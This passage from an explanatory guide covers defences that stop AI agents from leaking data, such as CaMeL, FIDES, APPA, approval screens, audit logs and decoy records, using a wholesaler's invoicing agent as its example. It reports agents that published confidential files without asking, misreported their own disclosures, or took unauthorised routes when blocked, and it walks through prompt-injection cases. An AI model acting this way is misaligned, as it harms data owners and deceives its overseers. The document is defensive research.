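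The wholesaler could prevent that by combining narrower limits. An email from A's registered address would start a session that can read only A's records, except the credit-risk note, and can reply only to the contact on file. The agent would still have all three abilities, so the design doesn't strictly satisfy the Rule of Two. But almost all the private data it could read would be A's own, and someone who forged A's address wouldn't receive the reply.

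In a stricter design, one session would read A's email without access to the ledger and choose a request from a closed list, such as "send current balance" or "resend last invoice". Ordinary code would then carry out the request using A's record. At worst, planted text could make the session choose the wrong request. A clerk would handle any email that didn't match the list.

The Rule of Two is meant to limit attacks, and Meta says it isn't sufficient against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. An agent that sends monthly invoices and reads nothing from outsiders satisfies the rule, but it can still quote the credit-risk note to A if it can see that note. Meta therefore presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

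### Leaks to permitted recipients

Someone on the approved list may still receive the wrong information. A's record might list a warehouse manager who needs delivery times but shouldn't see A's debts. The wholesaler would have to record what each contact is allowed to receive, and update this when A's staff change jobs.

Templates also copy whatever is in the ledger. If a salesperson has typed "slow payer, check before shipping" in the description of an order, the code will print it on A's invoice, even if no model makes a mistake. The wholesaler could take descriptions from its product catalogue instead, but then invoices would lose legitimate details, such as a substituted brand.

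Even a correct invoice can reveal sensitive information, because customer A may guess why it has new 14-day payment terms, and no limit on the agent can prevent that.

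## Tracking who may see each piece of data

A list of approved recipients can't stop the wholesaler's agent from sending customer A the wrong information, because A is on the list. Information-flow control labels each piece of data with the people who may see it and keeps the label attached as the data moves through the agent. Before a message goes out, ordinary software compares the label with the recipients. Computer scientists have studied the method since the 1970s, and several groups adapted it to AI agents in 2025 and 2026.

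### Reader sets

A reader set contains the people or groups allowed to see a piece of data. If an agent writes a message based on several records, only people who may see all of those records may receive it. The message's reader set is therefore the intersection of the records' reader sets:

R(message) = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

The software allows the message only if every recipient belongs to R(message).

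Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has also written to Alex. The emails' reader sets are {Alex, Priya} and {Alex, Marco}, so once the agent has read both, only Alex may see anything it writes. It can't answer Marco without asking Alex first. If Priya had copied Marco in, he would belong to both sets and the agent could reply without asking.

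The table below follows the wholesaler's agent as it prepares A's invoice. "Finance" stands for the billing and finance staff.

| Record the agent reads | Who may see the record | Who may receive what the agent writes next |
|---|---|---|
| A's line items | Finance, A | Finance, A |
| Credit-risk note on A | Finance, the sales manager | Finance |
| B's payment history | Finance, B | Finance |

By the end, the agent is not allowed to send A anything, not even a correct invoice. The credit-risk note alone excludes A, so leaving B's history out of the search wouldn't have helped. Reading more records wouldn't help either, because the intersection can only lose members.

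This strictness stops some leaks that a content filter would miss. The sentence "Other local shops settle within ten days" doesn't name B, but the agent wrote it after reading B's history, so A can't receive it. The same applies to the £18,000 total that let A work out B's debt. The software can block both messages without interpreting their text, because it tracks which records the agent had read.

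### Over-restriction

Blocking a correct invoice is an example of over-restriction, where a label is stricter than the content requires. Over-restriction happens because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context window influenced a model's text. The safe assumption is that all of them did, so one stray search result can restrict everything the agent writes for the rest of the job.

The simplest remedy is to use separate contexts, such as the sessions described earlier that open only A's records and leave out the credit-risk note. This works well for monthly invoices, but not for a job in which the agent must both read a confidential record and write to an outsider.

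Another remedy is to track each value separately instead of giving the whole context window one label. If a program builds the invoice from A's line items alone, the invoice keeps the reader set {finance, A}, even if the program also stores B's history elsewhere.

An agent's main model can have a second, quarantined model read text from strangers. The quarantined model has no tools and returns only a limited answer, such as a date or a yes or no, so instructions planted in the text never reach the model that can send emails. The answer still has the same reader set as the text (the people allowed to see it), so quarantine alone doesn't make a confidential fact safe to send.

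Information from a restricted record sometimes has to be shared with someone who may not see the record itself. Security researchers call the approved release of such information declassification. For example, customer A needs to know its new 14-day payment terms, which come from the credit-risk note. Someone in finance must therefore approve telling A the terms but not the reasons for them, either for each email or once in a general rule.

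### Trusted and untrusted data

Reader sets restrict where data can go, but an attacker could still misuse an agent within those limits, for example by making it cancel an order. Most of these systems therefore add a second label that marks data as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from both kinds is untrusted.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two rules based on these labels. One allows an important action only if no untrusted data influenced it. The other allows data to go only to people in its reader set. A company can enforce both rules or accept a message that satisfies either one.

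The either-or version lets an agent send data outside the reader set if nothing untrusted influenced the decision, on the assumption that the user intended it. A sample policy that Microsoft published for Teams messages works this way. This is convenient, but it doesn't stop over-sharing. If the wholesaler's agent reads only the company's own ledger and then quotes the credit-risk note in an email to A, the email goes out because no untrusted data played a part. To prevent over-sharing, the wholesaler has to enforce the reader set every time.

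### CaMeL

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced CaMeL in 2025. It combines a quarantined model with a separate label for every value. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. At the wholesaler, the steps would be:

1. A planning model sees the clerk's request and the tool descriptions, but no records. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python, which might fetch A's line items, create the invoice and email it to A's billing contact.
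2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the results as variables that the planning model never sees.
3. If the program needs a fact from free text, such as a delivery date in an email, a quarantined model extracts it in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Values calculated from others inherit their restrictions.
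5. Before each tool call, a policy written for that tool checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

An instruction planted in an email can't add a step, because the planning model wrote the program before the system read the email. But the instruction could still corrupt a value. The two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023 had this weakness. If a user asked the assistant to send Bob a document and Bob's address was in meeting notes, text planted in the notes could make the quarantined model return an attacker's address. CaMeL labels the address as coming from the notes, so the policy can block its use or require the user's approval.

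CaMeL would allow A's invoice to be sent because the program builds it from records that A may see. But if the program gave A's whole customer file to the quarantined model and asked for a cover email, the email would inherit the reader set of the note in that file, and the policy would block it. Storing the payment terms apart from the note, as suggested earlier, would avoid this.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in the original AgentDojo tests while keeping task performance comparable. Later tests by other groups found larger losses in task performance.

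In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL on 15 open models, 13 of them small. Attacks succeeded in 20 of 13,935 attempts, compared with 2,322 when the agents had no defence. But the agents completed only 24.9% of ordinary tasks, down from 59.4%, and used 93,700 tokens per task instead of 28,000. Small models often failed to write a program that would run, and the worst of them failed in 68% of attempts.

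CaMeL lowers task success less when the models are stronger. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks that a coordinating agent divided among specialist agents. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers had switched off the policies on who may read what, so a company that enforced such policies might see the success rate fall further.

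CaMeL is also slow. In a test reported in *ToolFence* (2026), it took 81.7 seconds per task, while an undefended agent took 6.31. That hardly matters for invoices prepared overnight, though a customer waiting in a chat would notice. Monthly billing also avoids some of CaMeL's other problems because the steps are the same every month, so the wholesaler could have a programmer check the program once and then keep using it.

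CaMeL finds a forbidden step only when it reaches that step, so a program can also fail partway through. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it runs and have the planning model repair any violation. This avoids wasted work, but the interpreter still has to check reader sets during the run, when the actual values are available.

### Passing data between agents

Protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't necessarily protect a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database, another sent messages and a third coordinated them. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

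The first two agents in the chain treated the planted text as data. But the coordinator put the summary inside its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions and wrote a program that sent the summary to both Julie and the outsider.

The fix was to pass instructions and data separately, with their labels intact. In a larger test, the attack success rate averaged 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately and zero with the fix. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the test doesn't measure how much CaMeL would protect that model against stronger attacks. A wholesaler that used one agent for the ledger and another for email would still need the fix, because B's history could otherwise lose its reader set when it passed from one agent to the other.

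Xu and colleagues propose CapLite, a lighter defence for small models. It sends messages only to recipients the user has specified, and none of the 13,935 attacks in the main test succeeded against it. However, it doesn't restrict what a message says, so the wholesaler's agent couldn't email a stranger but could still quote the credit-risk note to A.

### FIDES

CaMeL suits jobs with predictable steps. An agent that answers customers often has to read an email before it can tell what to do. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model plan as it works:

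1. Each tool result arrives with its labels.
2. If showing the result to the model would tighten the label on its context window, the software stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can pass the variable to another tool unread, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it.
4. If the model needs the full text, it can open the variable. Its context window then takes on the stricter label.
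5. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the company's policy.

The software can limit a quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a list. For example, the wholesaler's agent might use the model to check whether an email requests a copy of an invoice. A one-word answer can hardly carry a planted instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it. But the answer can still disclose a confidential fact, such as whether A is short of cash.

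FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means confidential data can't flow directly into anything an outsider can observe. An outsider could still draw conclusions from the agent's choices. If A usually received a cover email but got none in months when the agent had opened a credit-risk note, A could infer from a missing email that the agent had opened one. Costa and colleagues rejected a stronger guarantee that would cover such clues, because it would bar the agent from almost all outside communication once it had read anything confidential.

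*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES and the paper's own detector for over-restriction and missed indirect leaks. FIDES raised false alarms in 94 of 140 cases where no data had flowed from the source to the output, and it missed 23 of 40 indirect flows. In the same cases, the paper's detector raised one false alarm and missed three indirect flows. But in 14 other harmless cases, which involved several sources or similar topics, the paper's detector raised false alarms in all 14 and FIDES in nine.

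Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent, but with the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed without attacks.

| Type of task | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
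| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Adding checks to a basic agent prevented it from completing most banking and Slack tasks, because one piece of untrusted text restricted what it could do for the rest of the task. An agent with FIDES could complete some of these tasks, but was still far less useful than an unprotected agent. A better model helped: OpenAI's o1 completed 68% of travel tasks with FIDES, compared with 41% for GPT-4o. Both models are now old. The test hid only untrusted data in variables, not confidential data, so it doesn't show how well an agent would work if the software hid records such as the credit-risk note.

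A later Microsoft system, Prudentia, tells the agent about the labels and policies so it can plan around them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that this cut human approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. For instance, if an email contains ten tasks, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions.

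### APPA

When software refuses to send A's invoice, the clerk still needs some way to get it out. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, describe a system that offers the agent permitted ways to continue. It works like this:

1. The software keeps one label for the whole conversation, consisting of a reader set and a trust level. Each result the model sees can only tighten it.
2. Before a tool call, the software works out what the label would be afterwards, including the effect of anything the tool itself will read.
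3. After the call, it checks the actual result before the model sees it.
4. If it refuses a call, it lists the ways forward that the company's rules allow.

The second step matters for tools that read and send data in a single action. Suppose one tool fetched A's customer file and emailed it to A. Beforehand, the conversation's label would give no reason to block the action, and the software would detect the credit-risk note only after the email had been sent.

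To proceed, the agent can complete a required earlier step, get approval for that exact message, or run an approved program that removes the confidential parts. It can also open a separate branch of the conversation. At the wholesaler, a branch could read A's full file and return only the number of days in the payment terms, so the note would never enter the main conversation.

The branch starts with the main conversation's label so that the agent can't use the branch to escape restrictions on records it has already read. Returning only a number doesn't make that number public, so the wholesaler has to declare in advance that A may see it. The branch could also be misled into returning 30 days when the right answer is 14.

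If the tool descriptions and the checking software are correct, APPA guarantees that no message goes to someone outside its reader set without specific approval. The approval must come from a person, a fixed rule or another model that the company has authorised to grant that kind of exception. Each approval covers one exact message and can't be reused.

### The invoice reference test

One of APPA's tests hides a confidential token in an invoice's reference number. The user asks the agent to look up the invoice and email its status to the head of finance, then send a routine update to the whole company. The head of finance is allowed to see the token, but other staff are not.

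A content filter could easily mistake the token for an ordinary reference number. APPA doesn't have to recognise the token, because reading the invoice restricts the conversation to people who may see finance records. The software would then refuse to send even a harmless company-wide update. The agent can avoid this by reading the invoice in a separate branch.

This test is one of 20 office tasks in Kravchenko and colleagues' benchmark, which also covers keeping one client's records from another. They don't give a separate score for the test. Across 600 runs with three models, the protected agents completed 535 tasks (89%) and no attack succeeded. Without the protection, agents completed 88% to 93% of tasks, depending on the model and instructions, and attacks succeeded in 30% to 38% of runs.

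These results suggest that the protection barely hinders the agents, but the researchers designed the benchmark together with the system and repeated the same 20 tasks many times. On AgentThreatBench, a benchmark by other developers, no attack succeeded in 720 protected runs either, but the protected agents completed only 64% to 77% of tasks, compared with 83% to 98% for ordinary agents. Strict scoring explains part of the difference, because some correct answers lacked the exact phrase that the scorer required.

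The researchers also removed some of the ways forward and reran their own benchmark with one model. The completion rate fell from 88% to 56.5% without separate branches, and to 35% without the list of ways forward. No attacks succeeded in either case, so most of the drop came from excessive restrictions that brought no measured gain in security.

A smaller test, closer to the wholesaler's problem, included 30 messages that agents should deliver and 30 that they should withhold. APPA withheld all 30 forbidden messages and delivered 24 of the permitted ones. Two versions of FIDES that the researchers had set up withheld all 60 messages because their policies didn't link each record to its own recipients. FIDES can use reader sets, so this result reflects how the researchers configured it. A wholesaler that labelled everything "confidential" would have the same problem.

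### Missing and wrong labels

These guarantees depend on correct labels. If someone mistakenly lists A as a reader of the credit-risk note, the software will let the agent send it to A. CaMeL also needs a correct and complete policy for each tool, as *SPA* (2026) points out.

Most companies have years of unlabelled data. The wholesaler could label much of its ledger with one rule that lets finance and the customer whose number is in a row read that row. Old emails are harder to label. Costa and colleagues took an email's readers to be its sender and recipients, although people may since have shared it more widely. A simple rule can also mislabel free text. If a salesperson types a remark about B in the comments on A's order, the remark gets A's label.

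The software also needs a default for unlabelled data. APPA treats the people allowed to read such data as unknown and refuses to send it until an approved process has established who they are. According to Microsoft's documentation, the version of FIDES in Agent Framework, its software for building agents, treats unlabelled tool results as untrusted but public. This default is cautious about planted instructions but risky for confidentiality. If nobody had labelled the credit-risk note, a rule against sending private data wouldn't block it. A company can and should change this setting before it connects an agent to its ledger.

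### Deciding what to release

Labels can't determine whether a particular recipient should see a fact taken from a confidential record. Kolluri and colleagues designed their system to let users vouch for untrusted data once, but to require approval for each message that would release private data, because what is appropriate to release depends heavily on the situation.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) assigns this decision to a separate model, which checks the proposed message against the protected records and allows its release only if it is unrelated to them. This saves staff time, but the safeguard again depends on a model's judgment. If the credit-risk note were a protected record, the test, read strictly, would also block the 14-day terms, because they come from the note.

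Approval is safer if it covers only one version of a message. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a release applies once, to exact content and an exact recipient, so an agent can't get a harmless email approved and then add a sentence. The system can't control what the recipient does next, so if A's bookkeeper forwards the email, its reader set no longer has any effect.

Someone in the reader set can also receive too much. Because A may see all its own invoices, the software would allow an email listing two years of purchases when the bookkeeper had asked for one balance. A reader set captures only part of contextual integrity because it specifies who may see a record, but not for what purpose or on what terms.

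### Use in 2026

Microsoft has begun adding information-flow control to its developer products. Its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), published in May, announced FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework. Microsoft also worked with its subsidiary GitHub on an experimental version for the coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI. GitHub's connector can now label data from public and private projects if a developer turns the feature on.

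The Agent Framework version uses three levels of confidentiality instead of reader sets: public, private and a highest level for personal data and passwords. A's line items and B's payment history would both naturally count as private. If the wholesaler let its email tool send private data, A could receive B's history, but if it allowed only public data, A couldn't receive an invoice. The wholesaler could work around this by relabelling records for each job, giving the highest level to anything the current customer may not see. Microsoft has separately released experimental software that supports lists of readers for selected Microsoft 365 tools.

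Agent Framework can also apply labels without blocking anything, so developers can see what their policies would have stopped. The wholesaler could run a month's invoices in this mode and count how many correct invoices the software would have blocked.

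## Human approval, logs and breach reporting

When software can't determine whether customer A may see a fact, it can hold the message for a clerk to review. The clerk often knows things that aren't in the labels, such as that A has just complained about its new terms. But the clerk can catch a leak only by reading an approval request that shows it. Some leaks will get through anyway, so the wholesaler also needs a record of what its agent sent and a plan for reporting mistakes.

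### What an approval request must show

Suppose the wholesaler's agent asks the clerk, "Send the November invoice and cover email to customer A?" The question is accurate even if the email quotes the credit-risk note, so a clerk who relies on it will approve the leak. A useful request would show:

- the exact recipients, as addresses and not just names, including anyone copied or blind-copied
- the full content, including attachments, the note on the invoice and the HTML version of the email
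- the source of each item, such as "payment terms: from the credit-risk note on A"

The sources matter because a leak can look harmless. A clerk might take "Other local shops settle within ten days" for general knowledge of the trade, but would probably question it if the request showed that it came from B's payment history.

Ordinary software should build the approval request from the tool call, because the agent's summary may be wrong. In the Singapore and Korea tests, an agent disclosed a customer's risk flags and then recorded that it had kept them private. Planted text can also make an agent describe a harmful message as routine. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested 15 language models as approvers. The models refused 30% of bad requests when they relied on the agent's description and 98% when they saw the actual call. Seeing the call also led them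 to refuse 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. No people took part, so the test doesn't show how often a clerk would notice that a description didn't match the call.

After approval, the software should send the stored message rather than let the agent rewrite it. Some tools also let the reviewer edit a message before approving it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, which lets the reviewer approve, edit or reject. With editing, the wholesaler's clerk could delete the sentence about A's cash and send the rest.

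### How well people judge requests

Showing approvers more information helps them, but not enough to make approval reliable. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Planted text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the approver can't tell from the request that the file contains the raw rows the user prohibited.

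Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
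| The exact call, the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the message linked to its sources | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from the added information. Linking the message to its sources may have helped further, but 20 people per screen were too few to rule out that it made no difference. The links didn't help with the hardest requests, in which the forbidden data had passed through several files. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests with each of the last two screens.

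Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests in a set where half the requests were unsafe. A billing clerk might see one unsafe email in several hundred, and would probably be less alert.

### The Cyberhaven experiment

An approval step also fails if the agent doesn't ask the right question or doesn't wait for the answer. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports an experiment by the data security company Cyberhaven in which agents made both mistakes. The agents had to prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance. They could read internal documents, including customer data and board papers marked confidential. In 87 of 100 runs, the agent made confidential information public.

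The experiment used DeepSeek, Claude, Kimi K3, Qwen and GPT-6.1, according to 商傳媒's *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download, disclosed confidential information in 57 of their 60 runs, and in 16 of those they published entire confidential files. That leaves 30 disclosures in 40 runs for the other two, presumably Claude and GPT-6.1. As in the over-sharing tests described earlier, agents often recognised that the information was confidential and published it anyway.

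Agents could ask a simulated user for permission, and the user always told them to use their own judgment. In 69 of the 87 runs where the agent disclosed confidential material, it never mentioned the material to the user. In 54, it published before the user had replied. Even a user who refused every disclosure the agent mentioned could therefore have prevented disclosure in at most 18 of the 87 runs.

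These figures are a strong argument against leaving approval to the agent, but they are less relevant to approval that software enforces. If the publishing tool had held each report until a person released it, none of the 54 early publications could have happened. The person would still have had to find the confidential passages, since the agent usually hadn't pointed them out.

Cyberhaven measured the 87% rate on one publishing task in one simulated company, so it doesn't apply to agents in general. A real user might also have given stricter answers. Software classified most of the results, though human reviewers confirmed a disclosure in all 29 runs they checked. Cyberhaven (2026) has a commercial interest in the subject because it launched a data security product for agents on 5 November, but it did not include the product in the experiment.

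### Approval fatigue

People who face many approval requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, whose coding agents ask for permission to run commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading. But users reject 39% of the same agent's plans, which suggests that they review a whole plan more carefully than a single command.

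Anthropic also tested reviewers directly by paying 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replacing one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real programmer, and Anthropic used the result to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within a session.

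Other studies found that some users avoid the requests by turning on automatic approval. Of 16 agent users surveyed for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three read permission requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that weak user review contributed to 105, mostly because users had turned on automatic approval.

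Staff may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. A company therefore shouldn't take a long run of approvals as evidence that its staff trust the agent. The paper suggests stronger confirmation for actions that are hard to undo, which would include almost every email to a customer.

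### Asking about fewer messages

Asking users for approval less often doesn't automatically lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or posting the user's travel plans.

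| How the agent got permission | Average number of requests | Unrequested actions approved when the person was asked |
|---|---|---|
| The person decided every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| A model allowed routine actions and referred the rest | 10.0 | 46% |
| The person set rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 67% |

The people who wrote their own rules made the worst decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they decided little in advance, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Perhaps they assumed that their rules had already screened out anything serious. The "never" rules blocked 31 actions without anyone having to pay attention. Not every approval was a mistake, because some of the unrequested actions were harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight.

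Selective approval works better when software decides the clear cases. In Anthropic's study, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. In one real case at Anthropic, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, much as the agents in PixelLeak did with screenshots. The check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

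Hossain and colleagues also tested an automatic block, which compared each action with the user's instructions and the history of the files involved. It cut the number of attack runs that ended in a forbidden action from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one small model, and from 58 to 7 with another. With the block, each model completed four fewer tasks out of 120. The researchers suggest that people handle the cases where the software lacks the evidence to decide.

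Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who divides the work similarly. He relies on the automated check for all his own coding but personally reviews anything the agent writes to other teams.

At the wholesaler, software could block any message to A that draws on B's records and send template invoices without the clerk's approval. The clerk would review only emails with free text, new recipients or facts from a restricted record. If each review takes 33 seconds, as in the best version of the approval screen, checking 25 messages a month would take about 14 minutes, compared with more than four and a half hours for all 500. The wholesaler could also test the clerk by occasionally adding a message that quotes an invented customer's balance. The software would record whether the clerk approved the message but would never send it.

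### Recalling a message

Once A's mail server has accepted an email, the wholesaler no longer controls that copy. Microsoft Outlook's recall feature works only between mailboxes in the same organisation. Gmail's "Undo Send" holds a message for up to 30 seconds before sending it, and can't retrieve it after that.

Invoices are no easier to take back. Cancelling an invoice can stop A from paying it, but doesn't remove the email that the invoicing service has already sent. A shared link gives the wholesaler more control because access can be switched off, though this doesn't affect any file A has already downloaded.

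Delaying messages is therefore more useful than recalling them. The wholesaler could hold every message from its agent for an hour, or send the monthly invoices the next morning. If the clerk noticed another customer's balance in the first cover email, the clerk could still stop the others. Few customers would mind getting an invoice an hour late, but a delay would work less well for live customer support.

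After a leak, the wholesaler can only ask A to delete the message and confirm the deletion in writing. A has already read B's payment history, but the confirmation may reduce the risk that the information spreads further.

### Logs that link messages to records

If B complains that a competitor knows its payment dates, the wholesaler needs to find out which message disclosed them. The sent mail folder contains the messages but doesn't show where the agent got the information in them. A separate log should list every record the agent read, every tool call with its full arguments, who approved each message, and what the approver saw at the time. The agent must not be able to edit this log, and the log must not be based on the agent's own account of its work.

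Hossain and colleagues' approval system includes such a log. Whenever the agent creates a file, the software lists every source the agent used and the sources of those sources. If the agent summarises B's payment history in a spreadsheet and then quotes the spreadsheet in an email, the log links the email to B's history. The list deliberately includes records that the agent read but may not have quoted. For the wholesaler, the log narrows hundreds of emails down to a few that someone can read.

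Gaps in the log make violations harder to detect. With a complete log, the researchers' software caught 86% of the violations that could be recognised only from earlier steps. Removing the links between files and their sources reduced this to 60%, and leaving some events out of the log reduced it to 64%.

Several details are easy to get wrong:

- A log of tool calls misses anything a tampered tool adds later, so the wholesaler should also keep its mail server's or delivery service's record of the actual recipients.
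- A log that copies every record in full becomes another place from which data can leak. Record numbers are often enough, as long as the wholesaler keeps the sent message and can look up what the record contained that day.
- A record of approvals may not convince an outsider. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software packages that run agents and found none that produced an approval record which a third party could verify.

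### Decoy records

A log helps only after someone suspects a leak. Decoy records, called honeytokens, can give the first sign of one. The wholesaler could add an invented shop to its ledger, with a balance, payment dates and an email address that nobody else uses. No legitimate message would mention this shop, so a filter could block any outgoing email that contained its name with almost no risk of a false alarm, unlike the filters described earlier. If a stranger wrote to the shop's address, the wholesaler would know that its customer list had got out, even if the leak had bypassed the filter.

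Decoys are good at detecting bulk theft but poor at detecting small leaks. Suppose ten of the 1,000 records in the ledger are decoys and an agent leaks some records at random:

| Records leaked | Chance that at least one is a decoy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 100 | About 65% |
| All 1,000 | 100% |

An agent that sends B's payment history to A will almost never set off this alarm. A leak of the credit-risk note won't set it off either, unless the wholesaler also tests its agent with an invented customer who has an invented note. The wholesaler must also exclude decoys from its sales totals and ensure that the billing run doesn't send them real invoices.

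### Personal data breaches under the GDPR

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a leak can count as a personal data breach even if no attacker was involved. The definition covers breaches of security that lead to accidental or unlawful loss or disclosure of personal data, so an email sent to the wrong customer can be a breach whether a clerk or an AI agent sent it. The United Kingdom has kept much the same rules.

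The law protects information about living people, so the legal position at the wholesaler depends partly on what kind of business each customer is.

| What A receives | Likely position under the GDPR |
|---|---|
| The payment history of B, a sole trader | A personal data breach |
| The payment history of B, a limited company | Usually not a breach, except for details about named people, though B may have a claim under its contract |
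| The credit-risk note on A, a sole trader | Probably not a breach of A's data, because A is the person it concerns, but the note may contain other people's data |

The third case is a leak by the finance office's norms, but the wholesaler may have nothing to report to a regulator. A company that counts only legally reportable breaches will therefore miss some of the mistakes it most wants its agent to avoid.

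A company must notify its data protection regulator of a personal data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights or freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. It must keep an internal record of every breach, including those it doesn't report. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring companies to notify regulators only when the risk is high.

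The 72 hours include weekends. European regulators consider a company aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. If B emails a complaint to the wholesaler on Friday evening and only the agent reads it, staff may learn about the leak days later, and a regulator may ask why the company had no better way to notice complaints. The agent's software should pass any message that mentions a privacy complaint or a misdirected email straight to a person.

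The notice should include, where possible, the approximate numbers of people and records affected, the likely consequences and what the company has done about them. A company can send details in stages if it doesn't have them all within 72 hours. Without a log that links messages to records, the wholesaler might have to assume that its agent disclosed every record it could read.

### Responsibility for an agent's message

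Under the GDPR, the main responsibility lies with the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For A's invoice, that is the wholesaler. A company that runs the agent on the wholesaler's behalf is normally a processor. It has security duties of its own and must tell the wholesaler about a breach without undue delay. The wholesaler may be able to recover some of its losses from that company, but it can't tell B that the agent is responsible instead. A clerk who clicks "approve" doesn't take over the wholesaler's legal duties.

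A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar attempt to shift responsibility in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about refunds for bereaved travellers, and Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers. The case concerned bad advice, not a leak, and a small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, but a company would still be unwise to rely on the airline's argument.

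### The American Safeguards Rule

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, and breach-reporting duties vary by state and industry. One federal rule, the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule, covers certain financial businesses other than banks, such as mortgage brokers and tax preparers. Since May 2024, they have had to notify the Commission within 30 days of discovering that someone obtained unencrypted information about at least 500 consumers without authorisation.

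The wholesaler probably falls outside this rule because its customers are businesses. An accountancy firm that prepares personal tax returns would be covered. If its agent mixed up the recipients in a batch of 500 emails, as described earlier, one tool call could reach the threshold by sending 500 people's tax details to strangers.

The rule presumes that anyone who accessed unencrypted information without authorisation also obtained it, unless the business has reliable evidence that they didn't. A business whose logs don't show which records its agent disclosed may therefore have to report a larger breach than the one that happened.

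### Regulators' guidance on agents

Regulators began to address agents specifically in 2026, mostly by applying existing duties to them. In January, a report on agentic AI from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office said that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop or use. It also warned against giving agents purposes so broad that they process more personal information than they need. A wholesaler would take that risk if it connected its billing agent to the whole mailbox in case the extra emails were useful.

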